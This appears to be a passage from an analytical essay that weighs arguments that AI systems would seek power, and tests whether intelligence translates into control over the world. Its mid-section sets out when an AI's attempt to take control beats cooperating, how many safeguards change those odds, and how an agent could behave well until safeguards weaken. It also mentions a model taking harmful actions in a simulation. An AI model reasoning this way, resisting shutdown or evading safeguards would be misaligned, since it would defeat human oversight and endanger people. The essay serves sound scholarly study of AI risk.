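The general theorem compares two actions, one of which leaves the agent a smaller set of options than the other. It requires a symmetry: swapping some pairs of states must turn the smaller set into a copy contained in the larger one. For each goal that favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards of those same states then gives a goal that favours the larger set. Different goals give different partners under this swap, so goals that favour the smaller set can never be in the majority.

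This condition is hard to meet exactly, because the copy has to match step by step. It is easier to meet if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, because then only the endings have to match. Turner and colleagues apply this version to the video game Pac-Man. Moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. Avoiding the ghost is therefore better under most goals, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score. This result requires a patient agent, since one that cared only about the next moment would have no reason to keep its later options open.

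The theorem doesn't measure intelligence. Turner and colleagues use optimal choice as a formal substitute for "highly intelligent", so every agent they consider already acts optimally. Their environments differ in which actions lead where. In the example with four endings, even an agent that chose an ending at random would stay on 3/4 of the time. Competence does make a difference if an agent makes the best choice with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin between the two actions. Averaged over goals, it then stays on with probability 1/2 + q/4, which rises from 50 per cent for a completely incompetent agent to 75 per cent for a perfect one. If staying on led to 99 of 100 endings, the probability would rise from 50 to 99 per cent.

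Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the results to many imperfect decision procedures, provided that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect them from one outcome to another. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward used in their training.

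### Redrawing the choice

Suppose the agent can also choose which of nine farewell messages to display when it shuts down. There are now twelve endings, and nine of them involve shutting down. If each ending is equally likely to be the best, shutting down is the right choice for 9/12, or 3/4, of goals. This exactly reverses the earlier preference, although the agent's intelligence hasn't changed.

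Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network, and all it can do there is something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Thorstad argues that if we accept this conclusion, we can easily remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. If we reject it because a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same, we can no longer infer that agents will avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

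It seems right to reject it, because hardly any goal that someone would give an AI system depends on a farewell message. If the nine shutdown endings always have the same value, they count as one, and shutting down is again best for only 1/4 of goals. But the same question arises about sorting parcels and counting cars. Anyone who counts endings must decide which differences between them matter, and moving rewards around freely assumes that every state matters separately. On that assumption, very few goals ignore the vase in the corner of a room, even though most jobs have nothing to do with vases.

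The no-free-lunch theorems make a similar assumption, treating every rearrangement of values as equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good one.

The result still isn't arbitrary, because a working system can bring about more outcomes than a switched-off one can, and many goals concern things that only a working system can affect. But these are facts about the environment, such as its off switches, factories and networks, and someone has to include them in the description of that environment before the theorem can yield anything.

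The action that is best for most goals may give the agent less power in Turner and colleagues' sense. They describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most goals. This is possible because their measure of power averages over goals, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many. If one route is better than another by 0.1 for two goals and worse by 0.5 for a third, it is better for most of the goals but worse on average, so it gives the agent less power.

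### When taking pays better than trading

Benson-Tilsen and Soares studied resources instead of shutdown. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's state. Some actions in a region yield more resources than they use. A solar panel, for example, eventually generates more energy than it took to make. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and could achieve more elsewhere with that region's resources, every optimal plan takes resources from it. An agent that cares somewhat about the region will still take them if it would gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose in that region.

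They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose each 1 in the region where people live is worth 0.1 to the agent, and each 1 elsewhere is worth 1. Burning a 1 in the people's region and using the energy to make a 1 elsewhere gains 0.9. With the values reversed, the agent would strip the other regions to fill the people's region with 1s. In both cases the agent changes the region where people live, and the people may not want more 1s.

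In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the designers choose these weights and would presumably give the people's region a high one. They could also limit how much utility the agent can gain from extra resources, or tell it to ignore any action that people would probably consider catastrophic. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that designers can capture human values well enough, because those values are so complicated. They may be right, but the theorems don't show it, so the claim that a good goal is hard to choose needs its own argument.

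The model does help assess the hope that intelligent agents will find it more profitable to trade with people than to rob them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will trade only as long as it gains more that way than by force. They accept that trade may well be the easier way for an agent to get resources unless it is much more powerful than humanity as a whole, which depends on humanity as well as on the agent.

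In their model, the agent knows exactly what each action will achieve, so no attempt to take resources ever fails. To include that risk, suppose that full control is worth 1 to an agent, cooperating with people is worth 0.2 and a failed attempt to take control is worth 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth p on average, so it pays only if p is greater than 20 per cent. For other values, an attempt pays if:

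p > (cooperation − failure) / (control − failure)

| Value of cooperation | Value of a failed attempt | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.1% |

The last row might describe an agent that wants to turn the whole galaxy into paperclips, since people will never willingly give it more than a tiny fraction of what it wants. The third row might describe one that wants to run a good bookshop. The two agents could choose differently even if they were equally intelligent and had the same chance of success.

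The chance of success also depends on the agent's environment. Suppose that taking control requires getting past three independent safeguards, and the agent has a 60 per cent chance with each. Its overall chance is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, so with the values in the first row an attempt is slightly better for the agent than cooperating. A fourth such safeguard would reduce its chance to 13 per cent and make cooperating the better choice. People could get the same result with only three safeguards by making cooperation worth 0.3 to the agent. A more intelligent agent would presumably have better odds against the same safeguards, though how much better is a separate question.

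This calculation leaves out the option of waiting. An agent that expects its odds to improve may cooperate now and make its attempt later. So if an agent behaves well while an attempt would probably fail, that is only weak evidence of how it would behave if its rivals became weaker or a safeguard broke down.

### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that most of Bostrom's list doesn't follow even if we know nothing about an agent's goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

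One reply is that a superintelligence would find money and technology much easier to acquire. Gallow answers that the downsides of acquiring them are whatever the agent doesn't want, so we can't know what they are for Sia without knowing her desires. This is only partly convincing. Greater ability can reduce the time and energy a task takes, whatever the agent wants, although only the agent's desires determine how much it minds spending them.

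Gallow makes "random" precise by assuming that no possible outcome is more likely than another to suit Sia, that each is as likely to be better than average by a given amount as to be worse by that amount, and that how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes another. Outcomes include what Sia did to bring them about, so an agent that loves calculating π might dislike stopping to take over a power station, even if the power station would let it calculate more digits later.

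Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in a one-off choice between two. With more than two acts, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three tendencies.

Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with only one possible outcome depends on a single random draw, while the value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average over many draws, which is rarely very high or very low. The act with one possible outcome is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

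An agent with random desires also tends to keep them. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will choose the first prize. There are three possible outcomes: it keeps its desires and gets the first prize, keeps them and gets the second, or changes them and gets the first. If the values it currently assigns to these outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, one of the first two is the best 2/3 of the time. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result is more modest, since it concerns only how often random desires would favour preserving them, for an agent that judges each option by its current desires.

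Finally, Sia tends to make choices that leave her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for any of a hundred others, she will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be the best. The same mechanism operates in the case of one ending against three, so Gallow and Turner agree about it. But Gallow points out that having more choices is different from staying alive. In one game, Sia can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying, and she faces the same choice each time she survives. Only one plan starts with stopping, while many start with roulette, so random desires are much more likely to favour roulette. A plan to play five times gives her only a 40 per cent chance of surviving.

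Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that catastrophe is the default outcome. But this conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that Sia's attitudes to different outcomes are unrelated. An agent that wants paperclips values every outcome by the number of paperclips in it, so its attitudes to different outcomes are closely related, and a factory will help it in nearly all of them. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow agrees that this assumption is the right one to challenge, but asks critics which probabilities they would use instead. The request is fair because Bostrom's phrase "a wide range" of goals doesn't specify how much weight each goal should get. Gallow also notes that the tendencies can conflict, as when an action opens up more choices but makes the future less predictable.

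### Options that power can't rank

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis with weaker assumptions about random goals. Tarsney assumes that the agent cares only about final outcomes, not how they are reached, and doesn't value them all equally. He also assumes that no kind of goal is impossible and that any goal is as likely as the same goal with its values swapped among outcomes. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to outcomes.

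If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it lets the agent improve on the other position in every direction, practically every agent will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits the first description, because a living agent can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it. Free information fits too, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney admits that real choices seldom fit exactly, because nearly every action closes off some option.

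Having more options isn't enough by itself to make a path better for most goals. Suppose that one path gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Another path offers a choice of two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers X to Y will take the first path, and one that prefers Y to X will take the second. An agent with random preferences is equally likely to take either path, even though the second offers twice as many options.

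Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. The proof compares two positions that give an agent different kinds of control over a lottery. If the lottery has ten possible outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. An agent in the second can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. The table gives the expected value of each position for two kinds of goal.

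| Goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. To say which position is more powerful, in a sense that predicts behaviour, we have to know which kind of agent is more common. We face a similar problem when we rank AI systems whose order changes from task to task, except that here we have to weight goals instead of environments.

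The difficulty disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It includes every other kind of control, so no goal ranks anything above it. Tarsney shows that power close to this is almost as attractive. An AI system with a good chance of near-absolute power would therefore be tempted to seek it for most goals, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. But in a world with many strong rivals, even the most powerful agent can't get close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet life. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in such a world. It is most useful for prediction when an agent is already in a position to gain overwhelming control, and whether any AI system will be in that position depends partly on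 everyone else in the world.

Even then, an agent can gain power in this sense without taking any from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all happen to want the same toppings, and each would give way if another suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents will disempower others.

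### From most goals to this agent

Even if power is useful for most goals in some environment, a particular agent may not seek it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that certain things would help agents reach their goals, that agents will pursue those things, and that agents will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Only the third claim supports the argument for catastrophe, and it is much stronger than the other two.

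*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the two main accounts have problems.

Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions about an agent from rearrangements of its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't mean that Thorstad could easily have become that person. With blackmail and murder as further options, the four values can be arranged in 24 ways, and a crime is the best choice in 18 of them. That is three quarters, the same proportion as the goals that favoured staying on over shutting down, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime.

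Training similarly aims at particular goals. Developers can train a game-playing program to stop after forty moves, even if most possible goals would favour continuing. The number of goals that favour seeking power predicts behaviour only to the extent that training leaves the system's goals to chance. Tarsney accepts this and doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals. On Tarsney's account, the thesis becomes concerning when combined with the claim that developers can't be confident, before they release a system, that they have trained power-seeking tendencies out of it.

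Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that. OpenAI's GPT-4o was given only the aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, but when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the instruction better than a simple reward-maximiser would, but a model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with tools. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated copy of a real security incident, but it was recklessly pursuing an assigned task, which is far from trying to gain lasting control over people.

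An agent might also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about its goals, we have no more reason to expect this aversion than an intrinsic attraction to power. Developers can try to train an aversion into a system, and testers can check for it by giving the system a task that it would complete more reliably if it blocked its own shutdown. The tests should include cases in which blocking the shutdown would clearly work, because a system that leaves its off switch alone only when it has little chance of disabling it may have no aversion and may just expect to fail.

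## From intelligence to power over the world

Even if power would serve most goals, an AI system that seeks it may not get it. Many arguments about AI risk therefore also assume that greater intelligence brings greater control over events. How plausible this is depends on what "intelligence" means. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if it means the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. On this definition, the assumption is close to a tautology. If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, the assumption is an empirical claim that could be false.

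### Chimpanzees and air conditioners

Eliezer Yudkowsky supports the premise by comparing people with chimpanzees. François Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their environment. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky calls this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival in the wild now depends largely on what people do with their forests.

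Yudkowsky adds that if you showed someone in 1517 the design of a modern air conditioner, they couldn't tell that it would cool a house, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He thinks a similar but much larger gap separates people from chimpanzees. A much more intelligent system might likewise use strategies that we wouldn't recognise as strategies even if it described them.

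But people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as we do. They lacked five centuries of physics and engineering, so the air conditioner is better evidence for the power of accumulated knowledge than for that of intelligence. For most of the past 300,000 years, people with brains much like ours lived in small groups with simple tools and had little more control over the planet than other large animals. An individual can still be helpless without the right cultural knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills starved to death in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people knew how to feed themselves.

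This reply explains how human intelligence led to power, but it doesn't show that intelligence was unimportant. Chimpanzees have had as much time as we have but haven't built up anything comparable, so something about the human brain was necessary. An AI system also wouldn't need 300,000 years, because it can learn from what people have already written.

The comparison is a weaker guide to what would happen between AI and people. Chimpanzees, who could not accumulate knowledge, faced a species that could. People facing a more intelligent AI would have libraries, armies and other AI systems, and they would start out in control of nearly everything the AI needs. A large gap in intelligence led to a large gap in power in one case, but we can't infer from it how large the gap in intelligence has to be, or how long the process takes when the weaker side starts with such advantages.

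Patel instead looks at differences among people, arguing that physicists don't run the world and that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the authority of the government he leads, not because his brain is the best planner on Earth. This is good evidence that authority and trust matter, but people differ much less from one another in intelligence than they do from chimpanzees, so comparing people may understate how much intelligence matters. Similarly, height may not predict much about which professional basketball players score the most, because nearly all of them are tall, even though it strongly affects who becomes a professional.

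Patel does think that intelligence gives power to groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. So Patel expects automated companies to beat everyone else through ordinary competition, and doubts that a single AI will outthink them all. A reader objects in a comment on the essay that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could cooperate like a group, and could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people. If so, the distinction between individuals and groups gives little reassurance. It is an open question whether copies would cooperate that well, and they would still need someone to grant them authority or a way to act without it.

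### Six abilities that could decide the outcome

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom remarks that if we knew a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could actually do. He instead lists six abilities that would matter strategically if an AI far exceeded people at them. The first column below gives his list, and the second adds something each ability needs from the AI's surroundings.

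| Ability | What it needs besides the AI |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Chips and experiments |
| Strategy | Information about rivals, and time for plans to work |
| Social manipulation | People who will listen and have something to give |
| Hacking | Unrepaired flaws in systems that matter |
| Technology research | Laboratories and factories |
| Earning money | Customers, and a way to hold property |

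The list is a clear improvement on a general score because one can test for each ability separately. Bostrom also argues that an AI with one of these abilities could use it to obtain others, for example by earning money to pay for research. This is plausible where the conditions in the second column allow it. An AI that can't own anything or pay anyone will find it hard to make money from good research.

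The gap between the two columns is central to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. As quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they think the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded discussion, and they replace intelligence with capability and power. Power here is the ability to change one's environment. They attribute human power mainly to technology, and expect people to keep control of AI while spending more and more of their work directing it. On this view, the important question is how much power people hand over to AI, and a rise in capability doesn't settle it.

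*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, asks where the technology came from, if not from intelligence. It accepts Patel's point that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but observes that powerful people hire clever ones. Intelligence would then be necessary but not sufficient for power.

The reply has a better objection to another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. If AI is compared with a person plus an AI, every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement for the person, so the claim is true by construction. The same problem arose with Barack and Jaegle's automated city. Chess shows that the person's contribution can shrink to nothing. Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 that a person and a computer playing as a team would beat the strongest computer alone, but according to the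 reply, the person no longer added anything by about 2013.

Even so, for some questions it is right to treat people and their AI as one unit. If a rogue AI attacks a bank, the bank's staff will defend it with AI of their own, so the attacker should be compared with the staff and their AI together. The comparison with unaided people matters if the defenders' AI systems are much weaker than the attacker or won't cooperate with the staff.

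Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. One is that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which would rule out much of what Bostrom means by social manipulation. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. That is impressive for a model that is now old. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could talk them into giving up their savings or a password.

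### Playing without a queen

Chess games played at odds can measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player starts without one of the usual pieces. If intelligence reliably overcomes a material disadvantage, a superhuman program should win even when it starts without a valuable piece.

Early evidence suggested that greater skill at chess might not make up for a missing rook. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the blogger titotal, a casual player rated about 1100, played against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which started each game without a rook. Titotal got a draw after about 20 games and a win after about 30 more. Since then, volunteers have trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play without some of their starting pieces. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers and has published many of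 the results.

In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world at fast chess, played a match against Leela in which Leela started each game without one of its knights. Nakamura won only the first game (Kaufman 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). He did better when Leela started without a rook, but still lost the match (Kaufman 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Leela has even won a short match without its queen, against Jaan Ehlvest, who was once ranked fifth in the world (Kaufman 2025, forum thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*). Ehlvest, who was 63, blamed the loss mainly on moving too quickly.

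Slower games give people a better chance. An earlier post by Kaufman in that thread describes a match in which grandmaster Joel Benjamin, with an hour for each game, beat Leela at knight odds, though this was before a major improvement to the program. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) covers a match at an intermediate speed against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games at rook odds against 17 club players and masters.

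| Leela starts without | Opponent | Opponent's time per game | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes | 13, 2, 1 |
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes | 14, 2, 2 |
| Knight | Benjamin | 1 hour | 1, 5, 2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes | 7, 5, 2 |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes | 18, 8, 5 |
| Queen | Ehlvest | 3 minutes | 3, 0, 1 |

(In most of these games, players also gained a few seconds with each move.)

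Thinking time matters about as much as the missing piece. At rook odds, Leela's results in fast games against players in the world's top 50 correspond to a rating of 2909, higher than almost anyone's. Its results in Jerusalem correspond to only 2321. A player with that large a rating advantage would normally score about 97 per cent. Kaufman estimates that, with plenty of time, a player rated about 2400 would score evenly against Leela at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would do so at knight odds. In another challenge, Leela gave up its queen in return for the opponent's knight, in games of three minutes with an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, beat it over a series, by 20 to 14.

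The program's skill at ordinary chess doesn't determine these results either. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) tested how well Leela plays without a queen when it examines different numbers of positions before each move. With the usual search method, it won 23 per cent of its games after examining 100 positions, 35 per cent after 800, and only 25 per cent after 20,000, although more searching would have made it stronger in an ordinary game. A player without a queen needs traps, but a deep search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies, so it rates every trap as useless. Joshi's method stops updating the program's estimate of the opponent's replies after a small number of positions, so the search continues to allow for mistakes. The win rate then rises with more searching, from 37 to 58 to 82 per cent.

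This probably explains much of the difference between titotal's result and Nakamura's. A comment on titotal's experiment makes the same point, that programs which expect perfect play give up most of their attacking chances. With an extra rook, an amateur eventually beat one superhuman program, but one of the world's best players lost to a different one. So superhuman skill can overcome a rook, even though the first result alone might have suggested otherwise. The first program had the skill but chose its moves as if its opponent would play perfectly.

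Chess may still mislead us about the real world, in both directions. Each side starts with 39 points of material, not counting the king, and a queen is usually valued at 9. A player without a queen therefore still has 77 per cent as much material as the opponent, but an AI system that began with a few rented computers would control a far smaller share of the world's resources. A player with only a king can't win, however skilful, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

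The odds programs had also played over a million games online by December 2025, which gave them a lot of practice. They could lose a game and play another, whereas an AI that tried to take power and failed might not get another chance. The rules also stop a human player from asking a friend for help or switching the computer off.

On the other hand, chess leaves little room for surprise. Both players can see the whole board and know every legal move, so no move can baffle an opponent the way the design of an air conditioner would have baffled someone in 1517. The real world has undiscovered technologies and unknown flaws in software, and an advantage in skill may count for more there. The results of chess games played at odds show that a large advantage in skill can beat a moderate advantage in resources. How much skill is needed to offset a given advantage in resources depends on the time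 limit and the opponent, and the results don't show how much would be needed outside chess.

### What a thousandfold better measurement buys

Some systems give a much lower return on skill. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially. If errors double in every period of length d, the error after a time t is:

error(t) = initial error × 2^(t/d)

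A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches the largest one that the user can tolerate. Solving for t gives the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the forecaster can usefully see:

horizon = d × log₂(tolerable error / initial error)

The horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds d × log₂(1000), or about ten doubling times. If errors double every two days and a forecaster can predict ten days ahead, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the horizon to about 30 days. Reaching 50 days would require instruments a million times more precise than the original ones.

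The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small movements of the air double much faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in precision would then extend the forecast by less than the one before, and even near-perfect instruments might not allow a forecast more than a few weeks ahead. No amount of intelligence can overcome this limit, because the missing information isn't in the data.

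Forecasters can still improve a great deal before they reach such a limit. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. If errors double every two days, forecasters would gain the same extra day by reducing the initial error by about 30 per cent. DeepMind's gain came with a new model, which suggests that flaws in earlier models, as well as chaos, were making forecasts less accurate. The formula limits what better measurements can achieve, but we can't use it to work out how close today's forecasters are to the best possible forecast.

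A small gain can also matter a lot. If a city needs 60 hours to evacuate, a forecast that is reliable for three days will save people whom a two-day forecast would not. In a city that can evacuate in 24 hours, the same improvement matters much less.

Controlling a system often requires less foresight than predicting it. A cyclist can't predict how the bicycle will wobble a minute from now, but stays upright by correcting each wobble before it grows. Similarly, an agent that can measure and adjust a chaotic system several times in the time a small error takes to double may keep it on course indefinitely, even if it can predict only a short way ahead. But the agent must also be able to exert enough force. Nobody can steer a hurricane, however well they can predict it, because nobody has a machine that moves that much air. An argument from chaos therefore counts most against plans that an agent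 can't correct after starting them.

Human affairs may have limits like these, though nobody knows how quickly errors in political forecasts grow. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. *AI is not normal technology* considers this prediction nearly refuted. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public and would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027 if the trend stayed linear. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows AI to match the best people. If those people are already close to the limit, models will catch up with them and then improve very little, so the disagreement can be settled only by how much models improve after they catch up.

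### Problems that are too hard for anyone

Computer science seems to offer a firmer limit. One argument is that taking over the world would require solving problems that take exponentially long, such as finding the best plan among an enormous number, so even a superintelligence wouldn't have enough time to do it.

The claim about exponential time usually depends on an unproved assumption. One of the most widely used was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem for which Claude found a faster method. Under this hypothesis, any method that always answers correctly needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases with n true-or-false variables, for some constant c above zero. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October 2026. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, from the same month, OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked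 proof. The refutations also disproved a stronger version of the hypothesis and removed the support for many results about the difficulty of other problems.

So an argument from hardness to a limit on AI no longer works as it stands if it needed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though its conclusion may still be true for other reasons. Arguments that needed only the assumption that P is not equal to NP are unaffected. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. No one knows whether the two classes are the same, but if they differ, no method can solve every case of 3-SAT that quickly.

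The refutation doesn't by itself make large problems easy. Suppose a method takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, an invented figure that would also contradict the hypothesis. With 1,000 variables, this comes to about 10^30 steps, compared with about 10^301 for trying every combination. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would still need about 50,000 years to run the faster method.

Even a proven hardness result is weaker evidence of a limit on an AI's power than it seems. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that perfect play in chess takes exponential time as the board grows. Leela still beats human players, because it only has to play better than its opponent on a board with 64 squares. Delivery companies likewise plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest route through many stops is as hard as 3-SAT. To show that hardness will stop an AI,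 one has to show that the AI needs an exact solution, that its particular problem is among the hard cases, and that nothing easier would serve its purpose.

Ciphers come closest to meeting these conditions. An attacker who gets most of a key right may learn nothing, and the designers choose keys at random so that nearly every case is hard. If a cipher is unbreakable in practice, a far more intelligent attacker can't break it to read the message either. But the security of practical ciphers depends on assumptions about particular problems, and even a proof that P differs from NP wouldn't establish those assumptions. A more intelligent attacker may also ignore the cipher and trick someone into revealing the key.

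### Where the contest takes place

Limits on prediction and computation apply to people as well as to AI. If an AI can predict 30 days ahead and its opponents only ten, chaos limits both sides, but the AI still has a 20-day lead. A limit removes the AI's advantage only when people have already reached it or when neither side can make any progress. At a fair roulette table, for example, a superintelligence that can only place bets does no better than an ordinary player.

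The premise therefore requires an advantage in the environments that decide the outcome. Suppose a conflict between an AI and people could take place in three environments, with these invented chances of success for the AI.

| Environment | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | 0.9 |
| Persuading officials | 0.5 |
| Using physical force | 0.1 |

The AI's chance of winning the conflict depends on which environments it has to succeed in and who chooses them, not on the average, which is 0.5. If success in any one environment is enough and the AI can choose which to try, its chance is 0.9. If people can force the conflict into the environment where they are strongest, its chance is 0.1. If it has to succeed in all three, and the results are independent, its chance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5 per cent. Raising its chance of breaking into computers to 0.99 would hardly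 change this last figure and wouldn't change the 0.1.

Arguments that AI will take over often assume that the AI can choose among many ways to succeed, while arguments that it will stay under control often assume that it has to succeed at every one of many tasks. Both assumptions are about how the world is arranged. An AI that only needs to copy itself to a distant computer may have many ways to do it. One that needs a steady supply of electricity and new chips for decades has to succeed at many different tasks, or leave people in place to do them.

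People can also change the figures without changing the AI. *AI is not normal technology* points out that the American armed forces already use AI widely, and that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes". If an army put an AI in charge of its weapons, the AI's chance of success by physical force would be much higher than 0.1, even if the AI were no more intelligent than before.
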